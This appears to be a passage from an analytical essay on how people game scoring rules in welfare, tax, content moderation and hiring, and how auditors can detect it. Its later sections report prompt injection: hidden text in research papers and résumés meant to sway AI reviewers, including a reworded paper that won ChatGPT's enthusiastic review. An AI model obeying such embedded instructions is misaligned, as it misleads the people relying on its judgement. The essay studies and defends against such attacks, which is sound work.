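In Colombia and Medicare, the people who gamed the rule also supplied the information it used. A municipal official who enters interview answers can falsify the data directly, and so can an insurer that reports its members' diagnoses. The loan officers at the European bank were in the same position. All of them can reuse what they learn on many cases, as a loan broker can. Cofone and Strandburg's argument that people can rarely falsify an algorithm's data directly, and so usually have to change their behaviour instead, may still be true of most individuals.

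Households can also manipulate their own scores, on a smaller scale. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that households had done this at a benefit cutoff in a national welfare programme in the country of Georgia.

Tax records show most clearly that it matters who reports a fact. The US tax agency estimates that people fail to report about 1 percent of their wages, which employers also report, but about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports, such as much of the income from small businesses. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) examined the same tax credit for low-paid workers. Self-employed people's reported incomes bunched at the point where the credit first reaches its maximum, but those of people with only wages didn't. Both groups could read the credit's public formula, but only the self-employed could easily choose what to report.

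Agencies can therefore reduce gaming by getting facts from someone other than the claimant. For some benefits, Cnaf now fills in much of the income information from other records. It reports that a year after the change, recipients accepted 96 percent of the statements without asking for corrections.

People also gain less by gaming the formulas that select whom to investigate. In Colombia a lower score brought health insurance, and in Medicare an extra diagnosis can bring thousands of dollars. Someone who lowers her risk score only becomes less likely to be investigated, which is worth little unless she has something to hide. But the lack of documented gaming of investigation formulas is weaker evidence than the bunching in Colombia. Researchers there had everyone's answers and a known cutoff, whereas tax and benefits agencies usually keep risk scores private.

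Keeping a scoring formula secret doesn't help much when people can guess which answers count. A family that wants to look poor can leave a washing machine off the questionnaire without knowing the exact weights. After officials had gamed the first formula, Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that still found individuals manipulating their scores.

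## Content moderation: learning the rules from what gets removed

Content moderation, the enforcement of a platform's rules on what people post, gives adversaries many more chances to test the policy than lending or tax does. People who post on a social network often learn within minutes whether the platform has removed the post and can freely try again with different wording, whereas people who apply for benefits may wait weeks for an answer and can rarely reapply straight away. A platform's policy also applies to everyone else, so making detection stricter to stop a few determined people will remove more harmless posts.

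### How software finds a banned post

The simplest method compares each new post with a list of known items. On Reddit, volunteer moderators can set up a program called AutoModerator to remove any post that contains a phrase on their list. For a video, a platform can compute a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use special hashes that stay similar when the pictures look similar. Suppose the hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros, and the platform treats two videos as the same if their hashes differ in at most 30 places. A compressed copy might differ from the original in 12 places and a screen recording in 70, so the platform would miss the recording. Raising the limit to 80 would catch both, but it would also match more unrelated videos.

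Matching can't recognise new content, so platforms use classifiers, which learn from posts that people have labelled and estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. The platform acts on posts that score above a cutoff. It may use two cutoffs, for example removing posts that score above 0.95 and showing those between 0.7 and 0.95 to fewer people.

A platform can also give a language model its written policy and ask whether a post breaks it. The platform can then change a rule by rewriting a paragraph instead of labelling thousands of new examples. For Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, Clayton Bax read the code published by X, formerly Twitter, and reports that X combines a language model with fixed checks to find coordinated spam in replies. The model flags replies that look like spam, and the checks confirm or discard each flag. For instance, X discards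 a flag if the person who started the thread has already replied to the suspected account. If a flag survives the checks, X sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label that can limit who sees it.

### What a removal tells the poster

Users can learn a platform's moderation rules by testing which posts get removed. If a platform removes a post with two sentences, the poster can submit each sentence separately to learn which one caused the removal. Phrase lists are especially easy to learn this way because the same phrase always gets the same result. A notice that names the broken rule speeds up this testing, but honest users need the same notice to correct the post or appeal.

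Reduced reach, which users call shadowbanning when the platform doesn't disclose it, reveals less about the rules than removal does. Suppose someone's posts average 1,000 views, a demotion halves that, and the standard deviation is 600 either way. To learn whether a certain phrase leads to demotion, she would need about 23 posts with the phrase and 23 without it for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, whereas she could have learned that a phrase leads to removal from a single post.

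This slows down spammers, but it also means honest users can't tell whether a post was demoted or just unpopular. Some will guess wrongly and avoid words that the platform never penalised, much as loan applicants in the simulation by Ghalme and colleagues changed their features unnecessarily.

### Copies of the Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Matching couldn't have stopped the broadcast, because the video wasn't on any list yet. Rosen writes in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police.

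Facebook then hashed the video to detect copies. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that the company removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. Up to 300,000, or a fifth, got past the filter before Facebook found them. Screen recordings were harder to match, so the company added a system that compared the sound. Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* quotes Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of product management, who blamed the "proliferation of many different variants of the video".

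The figures include only the copies Facebook found, so the filter may have stopped less than 80 percent of all copies. If another 300,000 stayed up unnoticed, it stopped only 67 percent. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* notes that Facebook later put its total removals of attack-related content at 4.5 million items, and reports that copies were still on the site a year afterwards.

Not every altered copy was an attempt at evasion. Someone may record a screen because they have no easier way to save a video, but the recording is hard for the filter to recognize whatever the motive.

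Using one policy for every upload helped both the uploaders and Facebook. A version that got past the filter once could get past it again, but after someone found it, Facebook could add its hash and block identical copies from everyone. Facebook also shared more than 800 visually distinct videos related to the attack through a database run by a group of technology companies, so other platforms didn't have to find each version themselves.

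### Coded words and the readers they lose

Some people change their spelling or vocabulary so that readers will understand a post but moderation software won't flag it. Researchers call this algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) cites earlier interviews with content creators that produced 70 examples and connected them to moderation on TikTok. Interviews like these show that people try to adapt, but they don't measure how often the changes work.

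Fillies and colleagues measured this with language models. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recognised as such, and had the model pick out the six words in each that mattered most to its judgement. A researcher then disguised those words step by step, starting with the most important. Seven types of disguise at five levels each produced 700 messages. Seven language models judged whether each message contained misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to reconstruct the original words.

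Heavier disguise made detection less likely, and the decline was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise type. When the researchers used code words, GPT-4o-mini missed half of the statements after an average of 2.7 replacements and 80 percent at the fourth level of disguise. However, after a single code word, it could reconstruct the original statement only 40 percent of the time. With misspellings, the model could usually recover the meaning, but it still flagged more than 80 percent of the statements at the highest level of disguise.

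Evasion therefore has a drawback, much as it did for the fish vendors in Chile, who lost customers when they hid their hake. Someone who wants to mislead millions of strangers can't disguise a message so heavily that the strangers no longer understand it.

It remains uncertain how much harder disguised messages are for real readers to understand, because the study used models as the readers too. People who share a hobby or a political cause may easily understand a code word that a model can't. Fillies and colleagues expect such shared knowledge to let a group use heavier disguises. The trade-off between disguise and clarity is therefore probably a good defence against mass persuasion but a poor one against people who talk mainly to each other. Moderators can still learn a code word that millions of people understand.

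The detection rates also don't measure how often ordinary users' disguises succeed on a real platform. Unlike ordinary users, the researchers knew which words mattered most to a model, which probably made their disguises more effective. A platform can also use information the models in the study didn't have, such as who posted a message and what the replies say. Stronger models may also read coded text better.

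### Publishing a standard or a detector

In 2018, Facebook published the internal guidelines that its reviewers used to enforce its rules. Users could then read what the company meant to prohibit (the standard), but not how its software found violations (the detector). Someone who knows the rule against threats can comply by deleting the threat from his post, but someone who knows which phrases the software flags can reword the threat and keep it.

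The detector is a proxy for the standard, so Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for harmful gaming apply to it. A detailed standard may still help people write posts that only just comply. But the standard allows those posts, so if they do harm, the platform has to change the standard, and hiding it wouldn't help.

Reddit communities often post their rules publicly, while moderators can keep AutoModerator's settings private. They have a strong reason to do so, since anyone who could read a list of banned phrases would know exactly which ones to avoid. But the secrecy also means that honest users may have a post removed without knowing which word triggered the removal.

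Moderators have this problem too, even though they can see the settings. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators about Automoderator. According to Venkatagiri's summary in *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* (2020), they found a need for audit tools to tune the program's performance. A moderator can read every phrase on a list and still not know how many harmless posts it removes, because the same word may appear in an insult and in a complaint about that insult. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) notes that people still have to correct the program's mistakes.

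Language models blur the distinction between standards and detectors. If a platform puts its public rules word for word into a model's instructions, it has already published part of the detector. An adversary with access to the same model could give it those rules and test different wordings in private. If the platform adds secret instructions to make the model more accurate, it protects the detector, but the public standard no longer fully describes the policy the platform enforces.

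### Did people game X's published code?

X has published more of its ranking system than other large social networks, in several stages. The system decides which posts people see in their "For You" feed. As *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes the version released in March 2023, it first collected about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A model then estimated how likely the user was to respond to each post in various ways, such as liking it or replying. The system multiplied each probability *p* by a weight *w* and added up the results:

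score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + …

The weight for replies was 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in the version X published in August 2026. If the model predicts a 4 percent chance that a given user will reply to a post, that adds 0.54 to the post's score under the old weight and 0.20 under the new one.

People can see from the weights which responses to aim for. But unlike the European bank's loan officers, who could enter a customer's debts themselves, they can't enter the probabilities. They have to write posts that the model predicts people will respond to. They might do this by writing something interesting or by begging for replies, and either would raise the post's score.

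In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the weights the most important thing in the 2023 release. They weren't in the code, because Twitter changed them often and stored them separately. Twitter withheld the trained models to protect users' privacy. It also withheld the code for training its detectors for most kinds of rule violation, because it feared gaming. Narayanan thought it was too early to tell whether the release would make gaming easier, and noted that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it.

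X published its code again in January 2026. Researchers told Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that this release lacked the kind of transparency that would help outsiders understand the platform. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* argues that any political bias would now be in the trained model rather than in code that people can read. In May, X (2026) added a small trained model that outsiders can run, though Bax notes that the live site uses a larger one.

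Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which repeats a TechCrunch report, says the August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights and filters. X again kept part of its detectors secret. A note in the code says X left out the instructions for its spam-detecting language model to reduce "gameability".

Even without the instructions, the code was useful to auditors and spammers. Bax found that X doesn't run its check for coordinated spam on replies to people with fewer than 1,000 followers, and that it exempts government accounts and accounts with high internal reputation scores from the spam label. An auditor may object to these choices, which X hadn't mentioned in its announcement. A spammer could use the first exemption but would gain little, because few people are likely to see replies to a small account.

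Advice on how to use the code appeared immediately. On the day of the August release, Malk told other users in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that getting someone to share a link to a post was worth 40 times as much as a like. Four days later, Hutchinson (2026) passed on a Business Insider report about how to work within the system in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. A few people had read the code, and everyone else could follow their tips.

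By December, X's code contained countermeasures. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick found new labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Under this code, a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no points for the replies X predicts it will receive. The code also names a check for posts that ask people to copy a link, the action Malk had recommended in August. Mick couldn't confirm that the penalties were active, because one switch isn't in the public code.

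This sequence is consistent with gaming after the release, but it isn't strong evidence that disclosure caused the gaming. People begged for likes and replies long before X published any weights, and the company may have planned the labels anyway. No study seems to have compared posts from before and after the release.

X's updates could allow such a study. Mick records five successive values for the penalty X applies when it expects a user to mark a post as "not interested", from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December. Researchers could check whether people beg for replies less often when the published weight for replies falls, just as the loan officers' retries changed with the bank's cutoff. They would also need to know when X changed a weight on the live site, since a lower weight means fewer people see such posts even if users write just as many.

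*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* uses published code to reconstruct the 2023 system and study how false posts spread. But the weights have changed since then, and outsiders can't confirm that the public code matches the code X runs. An auditor still needs data from the live site to learn what X does today.

### What outsiders can check

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to explain each moderation decision to the user, including decisions to reduce a post's reach. Platforms must also send these explanations, called statements of reasons, to a public database that opened in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that earlier reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more, whereas the database covers individual decisions and platforms must keep it up to date.

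An auditor can use the database to compare how often platforms cite a certain rule, how much they rely on automation and how quickly they act, but not to check whether a decision was right, because it doesn't contain the posts. The platforms also supply the facts, like the insurers that report their own members' diagnoses, so *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) treats the statements as self-reports that need auditing.

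The law also requires platforms to publish the error rates of their automated systems, according to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). Users could learn from these rates how reliable a detector is without learning how to evade it. As Bax reads it, the act doesn't require platforms to publish code, model weights or the instructions they give to language models.

X has begun to show some users the labels on their own posts. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company as wanting people to be able to judge for themselves whether it is limiting their reach. The tool covers the past calendar month and is open to people who posted at least ten times in that month, so an adversary learns more slowly from it than from a removal. But according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, X can still demote replies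 from accounts exempt from the spam label, and the tool then has no label to show.

Auditors with access to a detector can test it directly. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) gave four language models the same text with and without signs of the speaker's ethnicity, such as dialect, and found that these signs could reverse a judgement about whether the text was hate speech. Such a reversal is evidence of unfairness, and it may also show an adversary how to evade the detector by changing something unrelated to hatred. A model that ignored such changes would be both fairer and harder to game.

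Auditors can also compare detectors with one another. *xList-Hate* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that language models often disagree markedly about the same content. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), some models differed from human labels more often than others, and one often differed on 70 percent or more of a set of posts. The researchers had told the models to adopt various personality types, so the figure probably doesn't describe an ordinary moderation system.

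Disagreement can show an auditor where to look, though it doesn't show which model is right, because people disagree about hate speech too. Suppose she gives three models a platform's published standard and 1,000 posts that the platform removed. If all three would have kept 150 of the posts, human reviewers can start with those. If the models split on another 300, the standard may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

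### Wrong removals and missed evasions

Auditors can find wrongly removed posts much more easily than evasions. Suppose people write a million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. A classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly removes 1 percent of the rest. It removes 18,900 posts, 9,900 of which broke no rule. An auditor reading a random sample of 400 removed posts will find about 210 mistakes.

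The 1,000 violations that the classifier missed are among 981,100 posts that stayed up. A random sample of 400 of these posts would contain no violations about two times out of three, and the auditor would have to read about 98,000 to find 100. She might not recognise a coded post even after reading it. If she reads only posts that scored just below the cutoff, she will find more violations, but she may miss well-disguised ones, which can score far below it.

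Complaints are one-sided here too, but in the opposite direction from card fraud complaints. People complain when a platform removes their posts, but members of a group that enjoys coded abuse have no reason to report it. A platform that calculates its error rate from successful appeals counts only wrongful removals.

Auditing only removed posts can make a weaker detector look better. If the platform in the example raises its cutoff, the classifier might catch only 70 percent of violations and wrongly remove 0.2 percent of other posts. The auditor would see the share of mistaken removals fall from 52 to 22 percent, but would not see the number of missed violations triple to 3,000. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the rule, since a missed advertisement does much less harm than a missed threat.

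To measure evasion, an auditor needs posts that she already knows break the rules. She could run a set of them through the detector without publishing them, and add new disguises as people invent them. That would show how well the platform handles known disguises, but not unknown ones. To find those, she could work undercover, like the shoppers in Chile, by joining groups where people use coded language, learning what the words mean, and counting how many of the rule-breaking posts stay up.

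## When many deciders use the same model

If a platform wrongly removes a post, the writer can usually publish it on another platform, unless both use the same moderation model. Job applicants and borrowers also depend on second opinions, which they lose when every employer or lender uses the same policy.

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten firms, each of which wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified people. If the firms have separate policies and err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they share one policy, the chance is 10 percent. The same arithmetic gives the chance that a dishonest applicant gets past all ten firms with a trick that has a 10 percent chance of working on any one policy.

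| Outcome | Ten separate policies | One shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten firms wrongly reject a qualified applicant | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| A trick works at all ten firms | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| A trick works at one firm or more | 65% | 10% |
| Average number of firms where a trick works | 1 | 1 |

A shared policy is safer than separate ones against someone who tries a trick blindly and needs only one job. It is more dangerous when people can find out what works and reuse it. If a broker needs 50 attempts to find a way past one policy, he needs about 500 to get past ten separate ones, but still only 50 if all ten firms share a policy. Likewise, the vendor of a shared policy can correct a fault once for all ten firms.

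The one-in-ten-billion figure holds only if the errors are completely independent. If 1 percent of qualified applicants have something in their files that causes all ten policies to reject them wrongly, the chance of ten wrongful rejections is at least 1 percent, which is 100 million times higher. Human recruiters can share a bias too, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study showed.

### Rejected everywhere for the same bad reason

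In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misjudges. They object when many deciders use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because the same person may then be shut out repeatedly for no good reason.

Suppose a hiring model marks down everyone who changed careers at 40 because the few such people in its training data happened to do badly. An applicant it marks down can apply elsewhere if only one firm uses the model, but if every employer in her field uses it, she may be unable to work in that field at all. This is one argument for awarding some jobs by lottery.

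An audit of a single firm could easily miss applicants who are rejected everywhere. The model may approve men and women, or Black and White applicants, at equal rates and still reject the same individuals at every firm. To find them, an auditor has to follow applicants from firm to firm. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms share one.

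### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Sharing a model can also hurt the firms that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use a ranking from its own recruiter or from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters judge independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

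Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each recruiter ranks her first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 percent of the time. If a ranking doesn't put her first, it puts her too low for either firm to hire her. The table shows a firm's chance of getting her.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
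| Its recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each has a 40 percent chance, compared with 42 percent if both had kept their recruiters. Each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm, but one can find her after the other has missed her, while firms that share the algorithm both miss her whenever it does.

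Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when the other firm used a less accurate ranking. In the example, though, the trap exists only if the algorithm finds the outstanding applicant between 75 and 84 percent of the time. Below 75 percent, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its recruiter. Above 84 percent, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

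The loss in the example is also small, since the chance that somebody hires her falls only from 84 to 80 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a related kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of hiring. Creel and Hellman's objection can still hold when the overall loss is small, because the firms may fill their jobs with good people while the same few qualified applicants never get one.

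### Different models that make the same mistakes

Firms could try to avoid these problems by buying models from different companies. Kim and colleagues tested how much that would help by comparing the errors of more than 350 language models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33 percent. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

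Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. The models date from 2024 or earlier. If the link between accuracy and similar errors has held since then, today's models make even more similar errors.

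Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate real résumés. In a simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If all the employers used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because every employer would pick the same quarter. But 20 employers with perfect judgement would also pick the same quarter, so the exclusion rate alone doesn't show how many rejections were mistakes.

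A shared model also doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. In another simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. Applying everywhere also helped less. With the shared model, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

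The firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory suggests. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did. Accuracy mattered more than variety in this test, which relied on the researchers' own ratings of 30 applicants for 15 jobs.

Shared errors are also a problem for auditors who use one language model to check another. Suppose a hiring model gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the auditor's model would make the same mistake in 90 of those cases. An auditor who looks only for disagreements will miss all 90. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. For the same reason, agreement among three models that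 a platform was wrong to remove a post is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

A language model receives both its instructions and the document it is judging as text, so it may treat part of the document as an instruction. Adding text to a document to exploit this is called prompt injection. One hidden sentence might sway the reviews of everyone who uses the same chatbot, though it could not sway every person who reviews the document without a chatbot.

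In 2025, reporters from the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers with hidden requests for a favourable review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The authors had posted the papers online before peer review. Most were in computer science. The research teams came from several countries, including South Korea, Japan, China and the United States, according to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*. FirstPrinciples reports that some authors withdrew their papers after criticism, while others called the text a defence against lazy reviewers who rely on AI.

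Such reviewers exist. TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* notes that reviewing rules generally forbid AI tools, but cites a survey in which about 19 percent of researchers said they had used a language model for some part of a review. If 19 percent of reviews involved a model, a paper with three reviewers would have a 47 percent chance of getting at least one such review. The real chance is probably lower, because researchers who have used a model once may not use it for every review. The authors' defence is weak in any case, since a hidden request could expose a lazy reviewer without asking for praise.

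### Hidden text in job applications

Researchers have much better data on job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on 196,682 résumés collected by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. One looks for text that a person would struggle to see, then asks a language model whether someone hid it deliberately. The other compares what a reader sees on the page with what a computer extracts from the file.

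About 1 percent of the résumés contained hidden prompt injections. More than 90 percent of these injections gave no instructions and only added material such as skill lists, which could also influence older software that counts keywords. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that the number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But Zhang and colleagues found that the affected share of résumés fell slightly in the most recent year, so the latest growth in the number came from more applications rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

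ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, reports a higher rate. According to Entrepreneur, it finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or about 10 percent of those it scans with AI. A company executive told The Independent that the share among all résumés was probably in single digits. ManpowerGroup's rate may be higher partly because it counts hidden text, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude accidental formatting.

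None of these figures measures how often the hidden text works. For ethical reasons, Zhang's team chose not to test that on real hiring decisions, and people make all of hireEZ's final decisions. Some applicants may not know about the text, because they used a template that already contained it.

Recruiters sometimes find hidden instructions in résumés by luck. *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted by The Star, describes a British recruiter who noticed one only because he had changed the résumé's formatting. Companies have since updated their software to look for such text. beSpacific's *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It*, which quotes the same story, adds that some recruiters automatically reject applicants who use it. If many employers use the same detector, an honest applicant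 whose template triggers it could be rejected by all of them.

### Do companies repair widely used models faster?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude language models to behave, warns that Claude's "errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. Partly for this reason, it asks Claude to avoid drastic action on its own judgement, for example when Claude seems to have discovered a fraud.

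They also discuss whether to give a model fixed rules or rely on its judgement. They think clear rules make violations easier to identify and the model harder to manipulate, so in this case rules help with both auditing and resistance to gaming. They still generally prefer judgement, because rules often fail in situations nobody anticipated, and keep absolute rules for a few extreme dangers.

People usually reply to worries about scale by saying that a popular model gets more testing and that one repair protects all its users. The hireEZ study supports part of this. If 1 percent of résumés contain hidden text, an employer that receives 500 a year would see about five, too few to build and test a good detector. Zhang and colleagues could use résumés from many employers, and hireEZ has added both detectors to its production systems.

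Some evidence also suggests that the models themselves have improved. Kingery writes that early language models often obeyed hidden instructions before the practice became widely known. Neil Gong, one of the study's researchers, says these attacks would have been completely effective a few years ago. Gong's statement is a recollection rather than a measurement, and the models may have improved for other reasons.

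Repairs can also be narrow. In a test described in Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, ChatGPT recognised one of the papers from the 2025 scandal and criticised its hidden text. After a slight rewording, it gave the same paper a far more enthusiastic review. The publicity had apparently led the model to criticise the famous example but not a close copy.

Changing the system's design may protect against more variants. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested defences on invented résumés. Filtering out suspicious text still let 16.7 percent of attacks succeed, while keeping the applicant's text separate from the screening instructions stopped all of them. Separation may not defend against a hidden list of false skills, because the model could still read the list as part of the résumé. hireEZ's comparison of the visible page with the extracted text is therefore useful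 too.

How much faster a repair has to be depends on how many gaps adversaries would have found in separate models. Suppose ten firms use ten different models, each with one gap, and adversaries find two of the gaps. If each stays open for 100 days after it is found, the firms are exposed for a total of 200 days. If all ten firms share a model and adversaries find its one gap, the vendor has to close it within 20 days to keep the total from exceeding 200. A shared gap also offers a larger reward, which may lead more people to look for it.

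Nobody appears to have measured whether vendors meet that standard. Researchers could try the same new trick on widely used and obscure models, report it privately to every vendor, and record how long each takes to stop both the original and reworded versions. Even a fast repair would protect only future applicants. The firms would still have to find the people the old model wrongly rejected and reconsider them.

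## Changing the policy: harder proxies, random checks and updates

A vendor that repairs gaps one at a time fixes each gap only after people have found it. A decider can also change the policy so that people gain less from looking for gaps, for example by using facts that are harder to fake or by checking claims at random. Some of these changes make the policy easier to audit, and others make it harder.

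### Features that are hard to fake

Dropping an easily faked feature usually makes a lender's decisions somewhat less accurate. Suppose a model that uses only confirmed income gets 12 percent of its decisions wrong. If the lender also counts the savings that applicants report, the error rate falls to 9 percent when they all tell the truth, but rises to 15 percent when everyone who could gain from exaggerating does so. If errors rise in proportion to the share of those applicants who exaggerate, the lender should drop the feature once more than half of them do. Below that, it can keep the feature but give it less weight, as the strategy-robust rules in Kenya did.

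A lender could instead look for features that people can improve only by becoming better borrowers. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) explains why past data may not be enough to identify such features. In its example, a software company prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same data, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

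They define the improvement that a rule *f* causes as

*I*(*f*) = average true quality after people respond to *f* − average true quality before.

If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. They prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which. Roughly, someone who could always find such a rule could test whether a feature causes skill by letting people change only that feature and seeing whether any rule made them better at the job.

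Rewarding a feature can improve an outcome even if the feature doesn't cause it. A coding test doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the score, rewarding the score improves skill. Rewarding a plausible cause can also fail to help. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality did not make them more productive. A decider therefore needs an experiment, or good knowledge from elsewhere, before it can assume that people who respond to its rule will improve.

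Harder proxies mostly help auditors, who can check confirmed income against the employer's records and test how the model uses it. But a lender that counts only confirmed income may refuse reliable people who are paid in cash, so an auditor should also look at who lacks the required documents.

### Random checks with published odds

A decider can keep a feature that people could fake if it checks some of their claims. Suppose a false claim gains someone 1,000 if nobody checks it and costs her 10,000 if somebody does. If the agency checks a share *p* of claims, she can expect to gain

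1,000(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 1,000 − 11,000*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 1/11. If the agency checks 1 claim in 12, she gains 83 on average by cheating, and if it checks 1 in 10, she loses 100. Even if she knows the rate is 1 in 10, she has no reason to cheat as long as she can't tell whether the agency will check her own claim. The agency can therefore publish the probabilities and keep secret only which claims it will check.

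The rate has to be higher if checks miss some false claims. If they catch only half, the agency has to check more than 2 claims in 11. The rate also has to be higher if the penalty is less severe than it looks. A claimant who has only 1,000 to lose will cheat unless the agency checks at least half of all claims.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example of an applicant who can either cheat or improve. She values approval at 1 and being caught at −1, so being caught leaves her 2 worse off than approval. She can earn a credential, which lowers her payoff by 0.6, or fake her income (0.3) or her assets (0.2). If the lender catches 5 percent of fakes, faking her assets lowers her payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so she does that. If it catches 40 percent, the average reduction is 1.0, so she earns the credential instead.

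By the same arithmetic, catching 20 percent of faked assets and 15 percent of faked incomes is enough, rather than 40 percent. The lender has to check both, because if it catches 20 percent of faked assets but only 5 percent of faked incomes, the applicant will fake her income at a cost of 0.4.

Checking more than this deters nobody else and harms honest applicants. If 2 percent of checks on honest people lead to a false accusation, a lender with 10,000 honest applicants wrongly accuses 40 of them by checking 20 percent, and 80 by checking 40 percent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks. With a penalty of 100,000, the agency in the first example would need to check only about 1 claim in 100, but an honest person it wrongly accused could lose that amount.

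Hiding the rate of checks doesn't help in their model, which assumes that applicants never overestimate it. If people guess 1 in 20 when the real rate is 1 in 10, secrecy leads them to cheat. If people did overestimate the rate, an agency would have a reason to keep it secret, but only until they learned the real one.

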